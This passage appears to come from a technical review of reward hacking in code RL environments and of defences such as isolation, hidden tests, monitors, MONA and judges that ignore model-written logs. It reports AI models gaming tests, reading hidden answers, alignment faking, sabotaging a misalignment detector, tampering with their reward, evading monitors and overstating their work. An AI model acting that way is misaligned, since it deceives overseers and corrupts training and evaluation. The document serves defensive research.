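Researchers have found real cases of each. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch in a public training set that made an exception for the exact item its test checked. Kevin's copied reference code also belongs in the first row, because the program passed without doing the work. The kernels that reused memory holding the correct answer corrupted the measurement. In an environment built for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a model learned to replace the function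 that ran its tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists public training environments that leaked secrets, including one that put the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

How the scorer works can be a secret too. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

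One exploit can have several targets. For example, an agent can read the hidden tests and then write a program that stores their answers. A model can also spread an exploit over several steps that each look harmless.

### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing two reward functions, such as the one used in training and the designer's true aim. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of policy $\pi$ under the two functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

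$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward and makes the true result worse. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

Suppose the reward for `second_largest` is the share of public tests passed, and the true aim is to handle as many valid lists as possible.

| Policy | Public tests passed | Valid lists handled |
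|---|---|---|
| Writes the one-line version | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Usually handles repeated numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stores the answers to the public tests | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The third policy ranks first under the reward but last under the true aim, so this pair of reward and aim is hackable. It would be unhackable if only the first two policies were available. A designer can therefore prevent hacking by ruling out policies as well as by changing the reward.

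Under this definition, a reward can be unhackable even if it scores unequal policies the same. Suppose the reward is 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise. Three policies that write an empty program, a half-right program and a correct program earn 0, 0 and 1, while their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable on these three policies.

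A language model can also choose between programs at random. A policy that writes the correct program a quarter of the time and an empty one otherwise has an average reward and a true value of 0.25. The policy that always writes the half-right program earns 0, although its true value is 0.5. Adding the random policy therefore makes the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, on the set of all random policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

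They acknowledge that this definition may be too strict. It counts reversals that training is unlikely to reach, and a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues for rewards that correlate with the true aim under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true aim than the reference policy. If the correlation holds, the public tests are still hackable by this definition, because the stored answers earn the most reward. The all-or-nothing reward is not hackable, because the policy that maximizes it always writes the correct program.

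Neither definition determines whether a particular program is an exploit. Experiments need a narrower rule, such as whether an agent opened a forbidden file.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The 20 tasks came from the large projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solved only sometimes and ran each model three times on each task. The sandbox had no network connection, and each project's history contained nothing later than the starting version, so the agents could not look up the answer.

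Gui counted three kinds of attempted exploit. The mildest was looking for later versions of the code through the version-control system or online. A more serious kind was searching the version-control system's raw storage for deleted material. The most serious was scanning the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests.

At least one of the eight models made an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to make attempts on harder tasks. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, both MiniMax models made attempts on nine. Gui flagged Kimi K2.7 Code on only one of those ten, for inspecting installed packages in a broken-build task, where doing so is ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8's only flag in all 20 tasks was for the same thing.

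Gui concludes that the models learned these searches in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui trained no models, so the study can't establish the cause. Some of the flagged actions, such as listing system libraries, have innocent explanations. Gui did not test whether instructions would reduce the attempts.

### Whether a warning helps

Planting an exploit and logging every use of it makes detection more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied it to 89 command-line tasks. Each task had a folder named `admin`, which held the reference solution, the held-out tests and a note describing them. The log flagged any run in which the agent read or changed the planted files.

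Five agents attempted every task under five prompts, for a total of 2,225 runs. One prompt had no warning, and the other four had increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of completed runs that the log flagged.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any exploit | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
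| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column of rates matters most in practice, because a designer rarely knows which exploit to forbid. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Gemini's rate rose, but there were fewer than 90 runs per prompt, so the increase could be due to chance.

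These rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, since the log covers only the planted files. But accessing those files isn't always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. After being told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the scripts inside it might still be acceptable.

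Half of the first accesses to the planted folder came in the first quarter of a run, whereas Gui's agents usually started searching after an honest attempt had stalled. The folder was in the working directory, so agents could find it immediately.

Roth and colleagues also tested four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models exploited 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. A rate from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when the available exploit is different.

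Telling a model which sources it may not use prevents more shortcuts than a general warning does. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 300 software repairs and used three judge models to read the record of each run. With the standard prompt, the models attempted a shortcut in 58.7% to 91.0% of runs. A prompt that forbade the use of published fixes, later versions, memorized solutions and local caches reduced this to between 9.4% and 14.2%.

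Disconnecting the network hardly changed how often models tried a shortcut, but it made success less likely. Qwen3.8 Flash Next succeeded in 79.2% of runs with a network connection and 34.0% without one. Ludwig and colleagues regard prompts as a supplement to isolation, not a replacement.

### When training rewards exploits

Warning a model against exploits can backfire during training if ignoring the warning earns more reward. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on what else a model learns when its exploits succeed. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about exploits, then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

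The model learned to use the exploits. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned with its developers' wishes. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in chat, but the model remained misaligned in programming tasks.

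An inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that exploits are allowed, was more successful. Models given strict warnings became much more misaligned than models given this permission. The proposed explanation is that a model allowed to exploit the tests doesn't learn to associate exploits with deception and sabotage. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses the method to train Claude, as a backstop meant to keep undetected exploits from leading to more dangerous behaviour.

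In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main results with Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect and described possible exploits in the prompt. Models that learned the exploits became more misaligned, but with an inoculation prompt they scored about the same as models that never learned the exploits.

Jose and Stastny also tried delivering the same message before the training began, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as acceptable. The model's statements about exploits became more favourable, but learning to use them still made it misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

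The evidence for inoculation prompts is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while the prompt was present and almost never after it was removed. But Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. The prompts also don't stop exploits during training, and a model rewarded mostly for exploits gets little practice at the real task.

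In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security evaluations, it attacked systems outside its task and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. Where no grader was apparent, the trained model seemed aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

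This pattern is narrower than the one in the 2025 study, but it may be harder to detect because ordinary evaluations without an obvious grader can miss it. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment that severe.

### Isolation, hidden tests and rules

The simplest protection is to separate the program from its evaluator. The `evaluate` function shown earlier runs the program on each input in a sandbox and compares the output with the expected answer outside the sandbox, so the program never has access to the answers or to the code that checks its output.

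This separation is harder for software repairs, because the tests call the edited code directly, usually in the same process. The evaluator can restore the original test files before running them, but the edited code may still detect that a test is calling it. Rajan found a patch that did this. Isolation also can't fix a weak test, because the test accepts the same wrong answer wherever it runs.

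Combining isolation with other measures can help considerably. Rajan cites a method that repeatedly attacks and repairs evaluators in an isolated sandbox. It reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Hidden tests make it harder for a program to store the answers, but hidden information can still leak in ways the designer overlooked. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) notes that building a project with its reference fix can leave behind files that reveal the solution. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning version histories, removing files that contain solutions and isolating each task from the others. Even after these steps, a model may remember the fix from its training data, because many public projects include it in their published code.

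Rules can reject a program before it runs or block an agent's access to certain files and sites. Kevin's evaluator gave 0 to programs that contained certain keywords, and IQuest-Q1's developers wrote blocking rules based on exploits they had observed. Such rules take little compute and give consistent results, but they cover only what someone thought to forbid. When MiMo-V2.6's developers attacked their own environments, they found many exploits that their existing clean-up procedures didn't cover. Rules can also reject legitimate programs, as a ban on error handlers would if a program needed one.

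### Monitors in the reward

A model used as a monitor can detect exploits that no rule describes, and the evaluator can subtract a penalty when the monitor flags one. Wong and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on contest problems, repeating each run ten times with the data in a different order. They used two monitors: a larger language model that read the program, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity.

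With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended with the model exploiting the tests. During training, the model learned to write exploits that the monitors missed, much as the Gemini 4 Argon penalty led to unmentioned shortcuts. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 90% or 70% accuracy, the simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Suppose one monitor misses a random 10% of exploits, while another always misses one style that makes up 10% of them. They start out equally accurate, but training can make every exploit use the missed style. The second monitor then catches none, while the first still catches 90%.

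A probe trained on exploits from the same environment suppressed them much better. But collecting those examples required several training runs in which the model was free to exploit the tests. Any monitor can also penalize legitimate programs by mistake, so a stronger penalty isn't always better.

### Changing the reward after an exploit

Designers rarely find every fault before training. *Avalon-M1* reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, even though the environments had been audited in advance.

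Once developers confirm an exploit, they can exclude the run from training or set its reward to zero. These choices have different effects in GRPO. Suppose a group of four attempts contains an exploit and a legitimate solution, which both score 1, and two failures, which score 0.

| Treatment of the exploit | Exploit's advantage | Honest solution's advantage | Each failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
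| Not detected | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Excluded | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Reward set to zero | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

IQuest-Q1 excludes confirmed exploits from training so that they aren't reinforced. Setting their reward to zero would also discourage them, but it does more harm when the audit wrongly flags an honest program. Neither choice undoes earlier updates, so if an exploit has already become common, the developers may have to return to an older copy of the weights.

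A test added to block an exploit can also reject correct programs. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known exploits, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct fix. A judge model then reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Every new test should therefore be run on at least one correct program and on the exploit it is meant to block.

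### Testing a reward before using it

Before training, a designer can score programs whose quality is already known. For `second_largest`, a small set might look like this.

| Program | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | the evaluator treats missing output as success |
| Always returns the same number | low | the tests have too little variety |
| Ends before returning an answer | 0 | the evaluator checks only for reported failures |
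| Stores the public tests' answers | low | the hidden tests are too similar to the public ones |
| Correct, but written in an unusual way | full marks | the tests depend on details the task doesn't specify |

Hand-written examples cover only the faults that someone expects, but a language model can search for others. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. In 22.4% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. A low rate may therefore mean that the model was too weak to find the faults in the tests, rather than that the tests are sound.

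Two correct fixes can behave differently on inputs that the task doesn't mention, so a difference isn't always an error. With Sonnet 5.5, 21.8% of tasks had a difference on an input that the task described. Some passing patches were the correct fix, and counting them as exploits would have raised Sonnet 4's figure from 22.4% to 28.6%.

Larger searches find similar problems. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) started with 1,860 command-line tasks, ran more than 40,000 attacks and released 331 exploitable environments. Such searches show which tasks can be exploited, but not how often models will find the same exploits in ordinary training. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from a public training set. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes.

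A designer can use a planted exploit to measure how often a model cheats before training. The designer places a decoy answer file in the loop's sandbox, runs the untrained model on a few hundred tasks and logs any access to the file. A low access rate is evidence only about that kind of exploit, however, and training may change the rate.

For creative work, or wherever correctness is hard to test, the designer can compare rewards with human judgements that were not used to build the evaluator. The sample should include many of the highest-scoring results, because exploits are concentrated there. Suppose 1% of programs are exploits and all of them are among the top 5% by reward. A random sample of 20 programs would include no exploits 82% of the time, but a random sample of 20 from the top 5% would include none only about 1% of the time.

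Monitors need the same check under the conditions where they will be used. Ludwig and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 87.8% of shortcut attempts overall, but agreement ranged from 77% to 95% depending on the prompt and network access.

Once training starts, the most useful warning sign is a reward that rises while an independent measure falls. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a simple version of this comparison on 30 programming tasks:

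$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Here $s_{\text{visible}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ is the share it passes of the tests the agent never sees. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), training without safeguards led Phi-4-mini to exploit its evaluator 99.9% of the time. Its true success rate on programming problems fell to 1.2%, even though success would have looked near-perfect from the training reward alone.

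A model can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones without exploiting the reward. The held-out tests may be harder, or the model may have misunderstood a case that the visible tests omit. A sudden increase in the gap during training is stronger evidence of exploitation, especially if the programs behind it share an unusual feature. If the held-out tests are used in the reward or in routine choices between versions of the model, the training process will start to optimize for them too.

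## Steps that shape how later steps are judged

An early step can raise a later reward by changing the evidence the evaluator uses. Suppose a model has to write tests for `second_largest` before writing the function. It writes ten correct tests, none with a repeated number, and then the one-line version, which passes them all. A reviewer who looked at either step alone might find nothing wrong. But if the final reward trains both steps, the model learns to write tests that its own code can pass.

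Plans and summaries create similar incentives. If a judge scores a picture against the model's plan, the model can get a high score more easily by planning a plain tower with no background. If the model writes in its notes that a beam of light is finished, the judge may overlook that it is missing.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define two kinds of reward hacking.

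- **Single-step:** the policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward.
- **Multi-step:** the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and gets a high return, and at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that return but not sufficient individually.

Storing the answers to someone else's tests is a single-step exploit. Writing weak tests and then weak code is a two-step exploit, because the code would fail better tests and the weak tests earn little reward by themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step exploits to be harder to detect because there are more possible sequences of actions, and because early steps can undermine later evaluations or lead to situations that no person understands.

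### What MONA optimizes

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_t$ that maximizes the current reward plus the expected later ones:

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the step's immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens later. The overseer can be a person or a model. Without the approval term, MONA is the greedy rule that Kevin's designers rejected. The term lets the model learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

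The table shows both objectives applied to the `second_largest` example. Test quality has a weight of 0.1, and the reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that pass. The rater scores varied tests slightly higher.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What ordinary training optimizes in step 1 | What MONA optimizes in step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
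| Varied | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Narrow | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the narrow tests despite their lower quality score. Process rewards don't prevent this if training still adds up the rewards from later steps.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about incentives, based on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its objective.

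In ordinary training, the paths through which an action can affect its objective run through the state it produces and every later state and reward. MONA limits these paths to the immediate state and the current step's two rewards. The action can still affect later rewards, but they don't count in its objective.

Suppose the lighthouse model submits its third picture with notes that the judge will read on the fourth turn. The third picture scores 0.40. The fourth has no beam of light, and the judge gives it 0.50 if the notes list the beam as missing, or 0.70 if they falsely describe it as finished. Under Kevin's sum rule with a discount of 0.4, the third turn gets 0.60 with the accurate notes and 0.68 with the false ones. Training therefore favours the false notes, although the pictures are the same.

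Under MONA, the third turn's reward is 0.40 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer doesn't notice the error and approves both sets of notes equally, training favours neither. But the theorem doesn't remove the incentive to influence the approval itself, so training still favours the false notes if the overseer finds confident notes more useful. MONA also gives no protection if the judge reads the notes when it scores the third picture, because the exploit then takes only one step.

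The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An action that sets up an exploit may happen to earn the most approval, or the model may pursue a goal that this training didn't reward.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems and evaluated it on 500. They prompted the model to be a bad programmer because it otherwise had little room to improve. Each run had two steps.

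1. The model writes ten tests. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates whether their inputs are valid and their expected answers correct. Its instructions don't ask for broad coverage. This reward has a weight of 0.1.
2. The model reads the problem and its tests, then writes the function. Its reward is the share of its own tests that pass, minus 0.002 per character of code.

Each method had ten training runs with the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the test-writing step. Separate tests, 10 to 20 per problem, measured true performance.

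Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on the separate tests. The paper plots these scores over training but doesn't state final values. Its example programs show that the gap arose because the ordinary model was already writing narrower tests than the MONA model after 300 to 400 training steps. For a problem about capitalizing letters in each word of a string, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model included whole sentences in its tests.

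After about 500 steps, the ordinary model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in every test and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. The length penalty gave the exploit a slight advantage of 0.016 in reward, because `return A` is eight characters shorter than `return sorted(A)`. Later, the ordinary model switched to functions that always returned the same value.

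The reason the MONA model kept writing good tests is less clear. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Filan objects that trivial tests are also correct and are the easiest to write. Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, replies that the rater probably favoured broader tests without being told to. The researchers didn't test a rater that rewarded only correctness. The model may therefore have written good tests because the rater preferred them, and not only because MONA removed the incentive to write weak ones.

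The MONA model could still store the expected answers in its code, which is a single-step exploit. The length penalty discouraged this.

### Summaries that carry hidden information

Another experiment in the paper is closer to a loop with a state summary. The model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary.

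A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher than this with almost no penalty from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its decisions.

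Free-text notes in a code loop could carry hidden signals in the same way. Checking the notes for forbidden statements wouldn't reveal a signal in their tone.

### Noisy approval and approval based on results

The paper tests the quality of approval in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two.

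The approval came from the estimated values of a policy that behaved as intended, with random noise added. With accurate approval, an agent optimized for one step at a time did the task as intended. With more noise, the agent failed more often, and training had to count rewards over more steps to succeed. Counting too many steps brought back the exploit. Even with heavy noise, a range of intermediate step counts gave good performance without the exploit.

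Approval based on results was more dangerous. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The exploit returned because the summary's tone also influenced the frozen model.

Methods such as MURPHY score a program by the revisions that follow it, so they conflict with MONA's rule. The overseer can still use some evidence from running the program. In the discussion of the blog post *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of a computer-use action. In the lighthouse loop, the overseer could then see the current picture but not the scores of later ones.

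### A partial replication and the cost of the method

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the grid-world result using data the original team had released. Ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with accurate approval led to the exploit in 0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

Heath also replaced the accurate approval with the output of trained classifiers. The best version never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to exploit anything, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The replication doesn't cover the test-writing experiment.

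MONA also removes the credit from later turns that Kevin's training used. A change that slows a kernel but leads to a faster one could earn reward only if an overseer recognized its promise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert policy if optimization is perfect and approval equals the expert's true expected later rewards. But a model trained with MONA may not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate.

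The designer must also choose the length of a step. A longer step lets the model do more before the overseer evaluates it, but leaves more room for single-step exploits. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps short enough to evaluate accurately.

In January 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for existing systems, because the risks were still limited and developers could monitor and fix exploits. The more serious exploits since found in coding agents weaken that argument, but they don't show that MONA would work well in a realistic code loop. Lindner, one of the researchers, said the experiments were not set up the way someone would build a practical coding agent.

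### Keeping the model's account away from the judge

A simpler protection is to give the judge direct evidence instead of the model's account of its work. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, tested this with 109 short generated videos, 59 of which lacked a requested event. For example, a person might pick up a mug but never drink from it.

Three open Qwen judges accepted 7% to 19% of the failed videos when they saw only the frames. When they also read a log that reported success, they accepted 78% to 90%. They still accepted 41% to 63% when told to ignore the text. Newer closed models were much less affected. GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 14%, and Claude Opus 5's didn't change on a smaller sample.

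Xu then simulated a loop that started with 36 failed videos and allowed up to four rounds of repair. The log contained the plan and a message that the video generator had run successfully, but no claim that anyone had checked the result. The table shows the results when the system regenerated every video the judge rejected.

| Judge and evidence | Videos the judge finally accepted | Videos that were actually correct |
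|---|---|---|
| 8B judge, frames and log | 100% | 28% |
| 8B judge, frames only | 100% | 86% |
| 32B judge, frames and log | 97% | 75% |
| 32B judge, frames and log with the 8B judge's verdict | 100% | 31% |
| 32B judge, frames only | 94% | 92% |

When the 8B judge was given the log, it accepted 72% of the failed videos before any repair, so the system could fix at most 28% of them. Training on these verdicts would reward failed videos, even though nothing in this loop was trying to mislead the judge. Removing the log roughly tripled the cost with the 8B judge, because the system then regenerated the failed videos.

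For the lighthouse loop, this suggests giving the visual judge the brief and the rendered picture, but not the model's notes or earlier verdicts. Text inside the picture can still influence the judge. When video frames had misleading subtitles, Xu blurred the text, which reduced the false acceptance rate from 50% to 14%, the same as with no subtitles. A drawing loop that blurred text would need an exception for briefs that ask for text.

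### Checking summaries against records

Some requirements concern the process, so the judge needs a record of it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into simulated customer-service runs. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly.

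The record used for judging should come from the environment where possible. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a judge uses tools to inspect what the system recorded during a run. One version has no access to the agent's reasoning or code and is instructed to judge what happened, not any account of it. The recorded material can still contain text written to manipulate an AI model, so the judge has to treat that text as evidence, not as instructions.

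In a code loop, the designer's code can compare a summary's claims with stored test results, file changes and error messages. A log may mark a command as successful only because it finished, so the check should use the command's output.

Rewarding good programs doesn't necessarily make the model's reports accurate. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) compared models' reports with exact feedback in an evolutionary search. The models were consistently overconfident. Selecting the best programs improved the search but didn't select for accurate reports.

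### Fixing the tests before the run

The model can't weaken the tests if the designer finalizes them before the run and stores them where the model can't change them. *CoHARL* (2026) shows why the storage matters. In its system, a model can propose changes to the code that runs the agent's loop. In one search, an automatic check rejected all six proposals because they tried to restore access to hidden tests.

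Fixed tests can still be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* points out that automated checks can show that tests run and that they distinguish some good programs from bad ones, but not that the tests match the task's instructions.

The model can also write additional tests, as long as fixed tests determine how useful the new ones are. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test whenever every correct program passes it encourages trivial tests. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, instead reward a test for how much its results reveal about the programs' scores on the fixed tests.

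Suppose two programs pass all the fixed tests and two fail them all. A new test that all four pass doesn't distinguish between them, so it gets a reward of 0. A test that only the two good programs pass gets $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A test that only the two bad programs pass is just as informative, but the method gives it 0 because the programs that pass it are the ones that failed the fixed tests.

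A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward had an average success rate of 35.9% on five programming benchmarks. Rewarding tests that all correct programs passed gave 33.9%, and training the model only to write programs gave 33.5%. So most of the benefit of training the model to write tests depended on the choice of reward for those tests.

These protections suit most code loops better than MONA because they still let an early program earn credit for later improvements. But they cover only the routes of influence the designer has identified. MONA, by contrast, removes the reward for setting up a later exploit even when nobody knows how the exploit works, as long as the overseer doesn't reward the set-up itself.
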